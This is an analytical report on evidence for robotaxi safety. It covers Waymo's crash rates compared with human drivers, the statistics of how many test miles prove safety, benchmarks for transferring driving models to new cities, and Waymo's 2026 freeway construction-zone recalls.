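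Police records include crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A benchmark based on these records shows what would happen if a machine replaced human driving as it is now, but not whether the machine drives as well as a careful person can. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

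Waymo therefore simulates such a driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes how it works. When another car starts to turn across the road, the evidence of danger builds up over a moment or two. NIEON uses how quickly it builds up to predict when an attentive person would react, based on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. It then brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, about 85 per cent of the acceleration of gravity, and may also swerve.

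Scanlon and colleagues began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them. The researchers excluded crashes involving vehicles or roads unsuited to Waymo's minivan, including roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72 crashes. They then simulated these crashes with Waymo's software replacing one driver at a time.

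The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, because it didn't make that move. In 39 other simulations, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre in 20 of these, and another car hit it from behind in another three. The remaining 16 required hard braking or steering. Waymo's software prevented 12 of those 16 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84 per cent.

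Two extra crashes out of 16 is a small difference. If the software and NIEON were equally good, there would be a one in four chance of the software doing better in both cases where their results differed. The injury results are stronger, since the software did better in all six cases in which at least one of them crashed. But all six involved someone turning left across traffic, so they are close to being one test repeated.

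NIEON also starts with Waymo's speed and position at the moment the conflict begins. The comparison therefore tests emergency reactions, and it credits NIEON with the careful driving that avoided the other 20 crashes. An attentive person driving the whole route might have avoided some of the 16 conflicts, or got into more.

Waymo uses NIEON as the standard its new software must meet in testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that engineers can make this standard stricter or more lenient by changing NIEON's response time, and compares this to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. A claim that the software beats an attentive driver therefore depends on the response time Waymo chose.

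Every case in the Chandler test came from a crash that human drivers failed to avoid, so the test will contain few situations that people handle easily and a machine doesn't, such as a closed construction zone. The results are good evidence that Waymo's software avoids many deadly human mistakes, but only its record on real roads can show how many new mistakes it makes.

### Fifty million driverless miles

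The best independent check of that record comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. It released the study by Teoh and colleagues as a preprint in July 2026. They used the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 for all companies with Level 4 vehicles, and found that 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents. They kept 736 of these and dropped the rest because the incident happened off public roads, the automation was off, or nothing that counts as a crash had occurred.

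The three researchers read the written account of each crash and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They aimed to ignore the company name on the door and the expensive sensors, which a light bump can break. They answered yes if an airbag had gone off, and usually no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did.

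They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of them with no human driver in the car. Those cars had driven 49.96 million miles, so their rate was

64 / 49.96 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent.

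This result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Teoh and colleagues read 372 accounts of crashes involving driverless Waymo cars and judged whether each belonged in the count. If they had counted all 372, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, or 83 per cent higher than the human rate. If they had counted only the definite yeses, it would have been 0.5, or 88 per cent lower. Waymo's rate would rise to the human rate if about 139 of the 308 rejected crashes belonged in the count, but it is unlikely that the researchers misjudged that many. Police were known to be involved in only 16 per cent of the rejected crashes, compared with 68 per cent of the definite yeses. The researchers also included every maybe in Waymo's count.

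Waymo's cars were in injury crashes 81 per cent less often than human-driven cars. Part of this gap is unrelated to driving skill, because a human-driven car always has someone in it who could be injured, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than people did, and other vehicles ran into them 40 per cent less often, although the 40 per cent difference could be due to chance. The three crashes with cyclists were too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than people.

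### Two crashes in Austin

The advantage varied a lot between cities:

| City | Waymo's driverless miles, millions | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

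Waymo's crash rate in Austin, which suggests that its competence did not transfer there, is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. At the human rate, it would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48 per cent lower than the human rate, and with one more, 55 per cent higher.

A confidence interval shows how little two crashes can reveal. If the cars' true average over that distance were 0.24 crashes, they would have two or more only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 7.2, they would have two or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. Dividing both numbers by 0.555 million miles gives a 95 per cent interval of

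0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles

so the cars could have been eight times safer than Austin's drivers or nearly four times more dangerous. San Francisco's interval, by the same method, runs from 1.0 to 2.3, only just below the human rate of 2.40.

Combining the cities creates another problem, because Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix while people drove most of theirs elsewhere. Multiplying each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives the number of crashes that people would have had on Waymo's mix of cities:

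28.2 × 4.63 + 16.03 × 2.40 + 5.17 × 4.01 + 0.555 × 3.48 = 192

Waymo had 64 crashes, 67 per cent fewer than the human count, so the mix of cities hardly matters. Phoenix still has a lot of influence on the comparison. Drivers in Arizona have to report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. The lower threshold may add minor crashes to the human count and make Waymo look better in Phoenix.

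Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of the data for both driverless cars and human drivers, since Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study. About 22 per cent of the human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. The 68 per cent figure is therefore not evidence about freeway driving.

Even the remaining roads were only roughly matched. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Waymo's cars may have kept to safer streets, or they may have worked in crowded city centres where minor crashes are common. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no mileage data by speed limit. The IIHS president, David Harkey, appropriately qualified his claim in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), saying that the cars are safer "on a limited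 scale".

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a larger and more recent comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. That is 82 per cent fewer, or about 182 crashes where average drivers would have had 1,023. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent less frequent, with about three instead of the 58 expected from average drivers.

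The benchmark covers surface streets only. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, but doesn't say outright whether the 271.3 million miles include them. Including them would make little difference. If 5 per cent of the miles were on freeways and had no injury crashes, the rate on surface streets would be 0.71, still 81 per cent below the benchmark. The 82 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold on freeways, for which Waymo hasn't published a comparison.

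A more serious question is how Waymo arrived at 3.77. It assumes that police never hear about 32 per cent of human injury crashes, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Dividing out the first adjustment (multiplying by 0.68) makes the benchmarks comparable with the IIHS's human injury rates:

| City | IIHS's human rate | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark × 0.68 |
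|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

The two sources' benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high as the IIHS's. This seems to be largely because the IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo concentrated on the streets its cars use most. Because of this gap, San Francisco is Waymo's best city in its own figures, with 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, but the city where the IIHS study, which also counted crashes without injuries, found Waymo's smallest clear advantage.

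More than half of the 1,023 crashes expected of human drivers would have been in San Francisco, so the choice of benchmark for that city affects the overall result. With the IIHS's San Francisco rate, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would be 71 per cent instead of 82. Without any correction for unreported crashes, it would be 57 per cent. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the truth, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile and the IIHS region was much larger than the area where the cars drove. But 82 per cent is only one estimate from a range, and Waymo has fewer crashes than human drivers across that whole range.

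Waymo's record in Austin no longer stands out. Over 21 million miles there, it had about 11 injury crashes, compared with the 68 expected from its benchmark. This measure differs from the IIHS's, but the result makes bad luck a much better explanation than bad driving for the two early crashes.

### Objections to the comparison

One of the criticisms Waymo has answered is that empty cars have nobody inside to hurt. The company replies that its count includes injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags inflate whether or not a car has passengers. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82 per cent less frequent, so empty seats can't explain most of the difference.

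Another criticism is that the benchmark includes old cars. Waymo cites a study of 25 million driverless miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of recent models. The comparison still included drunk and distracted drivers, but it suggests that newer brakes and safety equipment account for very little of Waymo's lead.

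Waymo concedes that it can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage is a yearly average. People crash more per mile late at night, so a taxi fleet that drives a lot at night would face harder conditions than the human average, and Waymo's advantage could be larger than it looks. Waymo also concedes that its cities have no appreciable snow.

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the crash data incomplete. Crash rates don't include incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance without touching anything. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed by stopping abruptly. It has a fair reason, since police data also leave out untouched vehicles. But if driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do, the crash counts omit some of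 the resulting harm.

Waymo's low crash rates show that its cars handle common dangers well, such as someone running a red light. Its injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the benchmark. Waymo goes too far, though, when it argues that its cars must handle many of the challenging situations people face for the rates to be so low. The average can be low even if the cars fail in rare situations, especially if those failures seldom injure anyone.

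### Tesla and other operators

None of this evidence covers Tesla, which began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period covered by the IIHS data. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Without mileage, Tesla's crash reports can't be converted into a crash rate, so they can't establish whether its cars are better or worse than human drivers or Waymo's cars.

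Tesla would also have to separate miles with an employee supervising in the car from miles without one. A supervisor can prevent a crash by braking in time, so the crash record for supervised miles reflects the person and the software together.

Teoh and colleagues also lacked the mileage needed to calculate crash rates for Zoox and for Cruise, the General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Zoox had 10 crashes that a person might have reported, and Cruise had 50, 41 of them driverless. Such crashes made up 35 per cent of Cruise's reported incidents, compared with 18 per cent of Waymo's. Cruise's crashes may have been worse, or it may have reported fewer trivial ones. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results for Waymo may not apply to other companies.

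### How many miles would prove a low death rate

Injury crashes are common enough to compare, but deaths are not. Americans have about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it does no worse. Suppose the chance of a death in each mile is *p*, the miles are independent, and the fleet drives *n* miles without a death. The chance of this happening is

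(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup>

For 95 per cent confidence, a fleet as deadly as human drivers should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. Setting *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup> to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln 20 / *p* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Driverless Future, a commentator's blog, objects that the calculation should use fatal crashes, not deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This change raises the distance to 291 million miles. Counting the vehicles in fatal crashes, as Waymo recommends for other crashes, would lower it again, because many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle.

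Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but they don't prove that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. That figure assumes that nobody dies in any crash involving the cars, whoever caused it. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is also a national average that includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo drives mainly on city streets. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

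Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20 per cent lower. Over 4.97 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. The difference of 11 is 1.645 times the square root of 43, which is just enough for 95 per cent confidence. A fleet with a much lower death rate would need far fewer miles.

Some researchers think these calculations are too pessimistic because the calculations ignore what engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proposed a method that starts from engineers' earlier confidence in the car's safety and makes the most cautious assumptions consistent with it. In an example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the method cuts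 the required test distance from 275 million miles to 69 million if nobody dies. If 43 people die, it requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the standard methods. The reduction is justified only if the earlier confidence is, so simulations, design reviews and closed-track tests have to supply part of the evidence that the car is safe.

The assumption that miles are independent is also doubtful. When a fleet passes the same junction a thousand times a day, the last pass provides less new information than the first, and a fault at that junction could cause a cluster of failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculates how much confidence an assessor can have without assuming independence.

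Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change, but companies keep updating its software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a claim about the software's reliability only if they used the version the claim is about, and that each version needs some road testing of its own. If companies applied this rule to every update, each one would reset the count of test miles to zero. That seems too strict for a minor fix, but a company can't just assume that an update made nothing worse.

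Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because, it says, splitting them would weaken the statistics, and it says it checks each release separately before using it. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total at over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At Waymo's average rate, a version in service for those three months would have about 34 injury crashes, against a human benchmark of about 190. That is plenty of data to show whether the version still has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but 50 million miles is less than a fifth of what the calculation for deaths requires. An update that caused three extra injury crashes in some rare situation would also be hard to detect, because it would raise the expected total only from 34 to 37, and the actual total typically varies by about six through chance alone.

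## Taking a driving system to new cities, weather and roads

A company entering a new city has no crash record there, so it has to predict what the move will change. A driving system does three main jobs. Perception finds the road and everything on it, prediction estimates what other road users will do next, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. Some developers build a separate program for each job, while others train one end-to-end model that turns camera images directly into a planned path.

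Snow makes perception harder by hiding lane markings, and planning harder by reducing tyre grip. Unfamiliar signs affect perception, while local customs affect prediction, since drivers in one city may let a car merge where drivers in another would speed up. Road layout and traffic law mostly affect planning. Higher speed makes all three tasks harder. Braking at 8.3 metres per second squared, the limit for Waymo's simulated attentive driver, a car stops in about 8 metres from 25 mph but needs about 51 metres from 65 mph. If snow cut that braking rate to a third, the car would need more than 150 metres to stop from 65 mph.

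*CityGen* (2026) proposes training a driving system in Singapore, testing it in Boston, and scoring object detection, scene labelling and planning separately. Most studies of driving in new cities give a single score for the car's path, so readers can't tell which task went wrong.

### From Boston to Singapore

Researchers often use Boston and Singapore for these experiments because cars keep right in Boston and left in Singapore. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, after training it only on Boston scenes. Its planned path was on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston, and 1.06 to 1.32 metres away in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01 per cent in Boston to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent in Singapore. Letting the model adapt as it ran recovered 10 to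 36 per cent of the lost accuracy. *RoCA* (2025) used a different training method on another Boston-trained model, which cut its collision rate in Singapore by more than half, to 0.211 per cent, without any training there.

An open-loop test compares a model's plan with a recorded drive. The model never controls the car, so its mistakes can't add up. A car travelling at 30 mph and pointing one degree off course moves about 23 centimetres further to the side each second, and is almost a metre out of place after four seconds. In an open-loop test, the model's next plan starts from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car and has to continue from wherever its last decision put the car.

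Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give opposite results. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) used nuPlan, a collection of driving recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. They gave a planner extra training on the three American cities and tested it in Singapore. In the open-loop test, its average sideways offset fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, which looks like positive transfer. In the closed-loop test, however, its score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and its score for staying on the road fell from 0.97 to 0.76.

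This is partly because their open-loop measure records how far a path strays sideways from the direction of the starting lane, so it penalises a correct turn and favours a car that hardly moves. One method achieved a low offset with a plan that covered only 12 metres in eight seconds. The same weakness affects their finding about local data. Training on 20 scenes from one of three unfamiliar Japanese sites, mixed with older scenes, cut the average offset across all three from 12.4 to 6.9 metres, but nobody has tested whether the car drives better. The older scenes did prevent forgetting. Without them or a similar safeguard, the offsets in the four original areas rose by a combined 17 to 38 metres.

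In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to imitate Boston drivers, then tested it in closed loop by having it control simulated cars in Singapore. It reached its goal in 42 per cent of cases. A planner trained on the same number of Singapore recordings, 3,200, succeeded in only 55 per cent, so the change of city accounts for about 13 points. Most of the remaining failures probably came from imitating so few examples.

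The researchers then let the Boston planner practise on a map of Singapore, with local speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers. Copies of the planner drove all the cars. A car earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, and training penalised large departures from the habits learned in Boston. After a billion steps of practice, different versions succeeded in 87 to 94 per cent of cases. Off-road failures fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent. Similar practice on Boston's streets helped much less in Singapore, so the local map was important.

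Retracing the human drivers' own trips with the simulator's coarse movements succeeds in only 88 per cent of cases, so 94 per cent doesn't mean that the planner drives better than people. The simulator also supplied the positions of nearby vehicles, which leaves perception untested, and copies of the planner may be easier to share a road with than Singapore's drivers. (Waymo funds the lead author.)

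When Wang and colleagues tested the reverse move, a planner trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and caused a head-on collision. Throughout its training, keeping left and following the marked lanes had produced the same behaviour. But *TerraZero* (2026) describes a planner trained only on American maps, which learned by practising in simulation without human examples. It scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, compared with 0.748 for a planner whose training included Singapore. Switching sides of the road is therefore not an inherent obstacle for a planner that receives a good map.

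### German streets

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, is a larger closed-loop test. It took planners trained on nuPlan and ran them, without further training, on 1,182 scenes filmed by drones in four German cities and San Francisco. The scores below are out of 100.

| Driver | Familiar cities | All new scenes | Munich | San Francisco |
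|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | 96.4 | 90.7 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| CaRL, reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 57.6 | 86.5 |
| PDM-Closed, written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 57.0 | 77.8 |
| Diffusion Planner, imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 36.8 |
| PLUTO, imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 59.5 |
| PlanTF, imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 40.3 |

CaRL, PDM-Closed and PLUTO performed almost equally well in the familiar cities, but in the new scenes they differed in both performance and the way they failed. PDM-Closed avoided causing a collision in 89 per cent of the new scenes, the same as CaRL, but made only half as much progress as the human drivers.

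CaRL learned by driving in simulation, so it had practice at recovering from its own mistakes. When Canevaro and colleagues added persistent errors to the steering and acceleration in the familiar cities, CaRL lost 7 points and the Diffusion Planner lost 37. But CaRL's training also rewarded much the same things as the test, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of practice from that of having the right goals. It also can't separate the effects of German roads from those of crowds, because the new scenes contained far more pedestrians and cyclists than the old ones.

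The human baseline of 91 depends partly on the researchers' choices. They discarded scenes in which the recorded driver appeared to cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. They also relaxed several limits, for example allowing a car to go 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3. Under the usual limits the human score would have been about 65. Relaxing them was sensible, since the people were driving safely, and the planners still did badly under the same relaxed limits.

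Scores also depend on how the simulator models other traffic. In the scores above, the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the planner did. When simulated drivers controlled the other vehicles, PLUTO's score rose from 37 to 63, while the human score fell from 91 to 72 because the recorded human could no longer respond to what the others were doing. Simulating a new city accurately requires knowing how people drive there, which the developer doesn't yet know.

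### A human-level score without seeing the traffic

NAVSIM, a widely used test built from nuPlan's recordings, falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The model receives one recorded moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then carries out the plan while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths.

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) found that a model could do well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic. Instead of camera images, the model received stored impressions of earlier drives through the same place, along with the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command. It scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the same design with cameras and 94.8 for the human drivers. If the recorded driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the model only had to keep braking. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with longer routes that start from a standstill,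 removing the cameras cut the success rate from 30.5 to 9.5 per cent.

*DriveZero* (2026) claims to present the first end-to-end model to beat the human driver on NAVSIM. The recorded drivers had almost perfect marks for safety and comfort and lost points only for progress, where they scored 87.5. A version of DriveZero scored 92.5 for progress and above 99 for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, so it won by getting further in four seconds. This is weak evidence of human-level driving, because a model that can't see the traffic comes within four points of the human score on the same test.

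NAVSIM scores also benefit from familiarity with the streets. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes are within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the recordings again so that the training and test areas didn't overlap, trained models on the old and new divisions, and tested both sets on the same 7,941 scenes. The models trained on the new division scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower. A model without sensors, which couldn't recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

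The model with the largest loss had a gap of 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the spot in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. Its average score fell by six points, but the share of scenes in which it failed completely, scoring zero, nearly doubled from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent.

Löwens and colleagues at Bosch disagree that memory of places explains much. They removed Pittsburgh from a model's training, and its score there rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. When Poh and colleagues did the same with two other models, the scores in Pittsburgh fell by about 11 points. The Bosch team used a later version of NAVSIM, which also moves the car off its recorded path and generates new images for it, so remembering the exact place may help less. But their camera model also lost 3.4 points on Poh's new division of the data. Memory of places clearly raises scores on recorded scenes, and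 its effect on generated scenes is unsettled.

### Snow and freeways

Developers can extend a car's operational design domain by adding one condition at a time. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company does this for winter. Its cars first drove tens of thousands of miles in snowy parts of New York State, Michigan and the Sierra Nevada. Waymo then adapted the equipment and software. Heaters and cleaners keep the sensors clear, the software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from ordinary road, and the car changes its speed and braking when it detects less grip.

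Waymo then tests the cars on public roads, on closed courses where they can safely skid on ice, and in simulation, where engineers can practise rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Finally, it sets rules for when the cars may operate in each area, so a service that opens in Denver may still stop during a blizzard.

This is a reasonable plan, but Waymo gives no results from it. The road miles are too few to estimate a crash rate. The human rate in the insurers' study is about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, the expected number of crashes in 50,000 miles is 0.2, or one even if snow made driving five times as dangerous. Most of the evidence must therefore come from simulation and closed courses, and a simulated skid is informative only if the engineers have modelled the grip correctly. The human benchmark is uncertain too, because estimates of the extra risk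 in winter weather range from 19 per cent to fourteen times.

Waymo also moved onto freeways in stages. In January 2024 it announced driverless freeway trips around Phoenix for its own employees, and it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later its cars could use freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Scripps News, before it paused freeway driving everywhere. In a new area, the company normally maps the roads, then lets the software drive with a specialist at the wheel, then carries employees, and then the public.

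Each time a specialist takes over, engineers have something to study. But staged testing finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose that a car meets a closed freeway lane once in 20,000 miles and mishandles one closure in fifty. A million miles of testing would include about 50 closures, and the chance of no mistakes at all would be

0.98<sup>50</sup> = 0.36, or 36 per cent

A fleet driving 20 million freeway miles would then make about 20 such mistakes. Engineers can simulate more closures, provided they anticipate the kinds the cars will meet.

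### Detailed maps or none

A high-definition map records the position of each lane, kerb and signal before the car arrives. The journalist Nick Godt explains that Waymo relies on pre-mapped roads, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The British company Wayve does without such maps and trains an end-to-end model. Tesla's Full Self-Driving has used a somewhat similar approach, according to Fortune (2024). The versions of the Wayve and Tesla systems that Godt described required a driver to supervise.

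Löwens and colleagues roughly measured how much a map contributes. On NAVSIM, a model that received only the car's own motion and navigation command scored 72.9. Adding a detailed map raised the score to 86.6, a gain about two-thirds as large as the one from adding cameras. The map's share may be this large partly because NAVSIM rewards knowledge of the road more than attention to traffic. A map also becomes wrong when a crew closes a lane, and the car then has to rely on its sensors.

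A car without a stored map avoids this conflict but may still have learned the streets it trained on. In experiments by Poh and colleagues, models drew roads that no camera could see, because training drives had passed them. Models trained without map drawing still did better in familiar places. Wayve says its model "doesn't memorise routes". Researchers could check this by comparing its driving on familiar and unfamiliar streets in the same city.

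Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities in 90 days, with no retraining for any region. Wayve's test fleet had never driven in 62 per cent of these cities. The company already had a little data from carmakers and other partners for 47 per cent of the 90, and had no data for only 14 per cent, or about 13 cities. The drives totalled more than 10,000 hours, all supervised, and Wayve doesn't say how often the supervisors took over. Wayve (2026) later reported a total of over 500 cities in a year. These drives show that the model can operate in many places with a person ready to intervene, but not how safely it would drive alone.

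Wayve has also claimed quick adaptation to American roads. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports that 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks, brought the system's performance close to its level in Britain. UKTN (2025) describes performance in the two countries as equivalent. Both reports rest on Wayve's own tests. Tesla has not published driverless mileage, so there is even less to compare.

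Detailed maps and broad training can be combined. Wang and colleagues' planner used driving habits learned in one city with a map of another, and it did only slightly worse than a planner that also trained on recordings of local drivers. Both approaches can also use practice in the new city. We can't tell from Waymo's longer driverless record which approach transfers better, because its system differs from the others in sensors, data and much else.

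### What a successful launch shows

Developers usually adapt a driving system to a city before opening a robotaxi service there. Wang and colleagues describe the normal method as collecting data on human driving in the city and training the model further on it, and they cite Waymo's manually driven test rides in Tokyo. The service may also have new maps and remote staff who help cars that get stuck. Waymo's low injury rate in Austin therefore shows that the whole operation works well there, but not how the software would have driven on its first day without those preparations.

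Passengers have little reason to care whether a system's driving skill carried over from earlier cities or was learned locally, but the difference matters for predicting the next launch. If a company needed 1,000 hours of local driving in its first city, 500 in the second and 50 in the tenth to reach the same standard, that would be good evidence of positive transfer, as long as the later cities weren't easier. The comparison should also include help from remote staff, because a system that needs less local data but twice as much remote help may not have transferred any better.

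The pace of launches is a poor substitute for such figures. When California expanded the area where Waymo may operate in November 2025, CBS News reported that the company still needed approval from the state's utilities commission to serve San Diego and expected its first riders there in mid-2026. Regulators or business plans can cause a delay like that as easily as the software can. Driving in the 13 cities where Wayve had no earlier data is a much better test of transfer, and the number of times supervisors had to take over there would be more informative than a longer list of cities.

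## Recalls, investigations and bans

Once a driverless service opens to the public, recall filings, investigations and news reports describe its mistakes individually. They can reveal failures that barely change its crash rate. If a Waymo car had driven into a freeway work crew and badly hurt three people, the company's total of about 182 injury crashes would have risen by only one, and its rate would still have been 82 per cent below the human benchmark.

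Waymo owns all its cars, so in a recall it changes their software or restricts where they drive. It also reports the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Much of the public information about the causes therefore comes from Waymo. When a car does something dangerous, it may have failed to detect something, prioritized the wrong thing, or lacked a rule for the situation, and each fault needs a different fix.

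### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a freeway construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs, although the closures were planned. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes.

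On 18 May, seven Waymo robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car drove through a construction zone that month while police chased it. He remembered signs, lights and the car speeding up, and he told his fiancée they were going to die. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, and in June it recalled all 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver.

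In the filing, Waymo attributes the May events to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A car with the first fault might move into a closed lane to keep clear of a truck. The second fault is harder to define, because a car that passes between two cones without hitting either has probably detected both as objects, but it has failed to recognise that a row of cones marks a boundary.

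The recall covered only cars capable of driverless freeway travel, which suggests that what the cars had learned about roadworks on city streets did not fully transfer to freeways. A Waymo engineering director had said that construction can take different forms on freeways.

Waymo's correction addressed both possible causes. According to the amended filing that NHTSA received on 2 July, the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its procedures for avoiding planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that entered one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. According to the filing, the cars first returned to freeways on 25 June, but *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that rides returned in late July. Waymo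 may have driven without public passengers between those dates.

The correction did not prevent further incidents. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold traffic back so crews can clear the road ahead. It briefly used the shoulder, according to Rivers. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports, citing the Highway Patrol, that several officers had to block the car with their cruisers to keep it back.

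Waymo's summer update had improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The patrol was clearing debris from an open freeway, so the improvement may not have applied, which would have left the car without a rule for the situation. People can usually work out what a row of police cars across the road means, even if they have never seen a traffic break.

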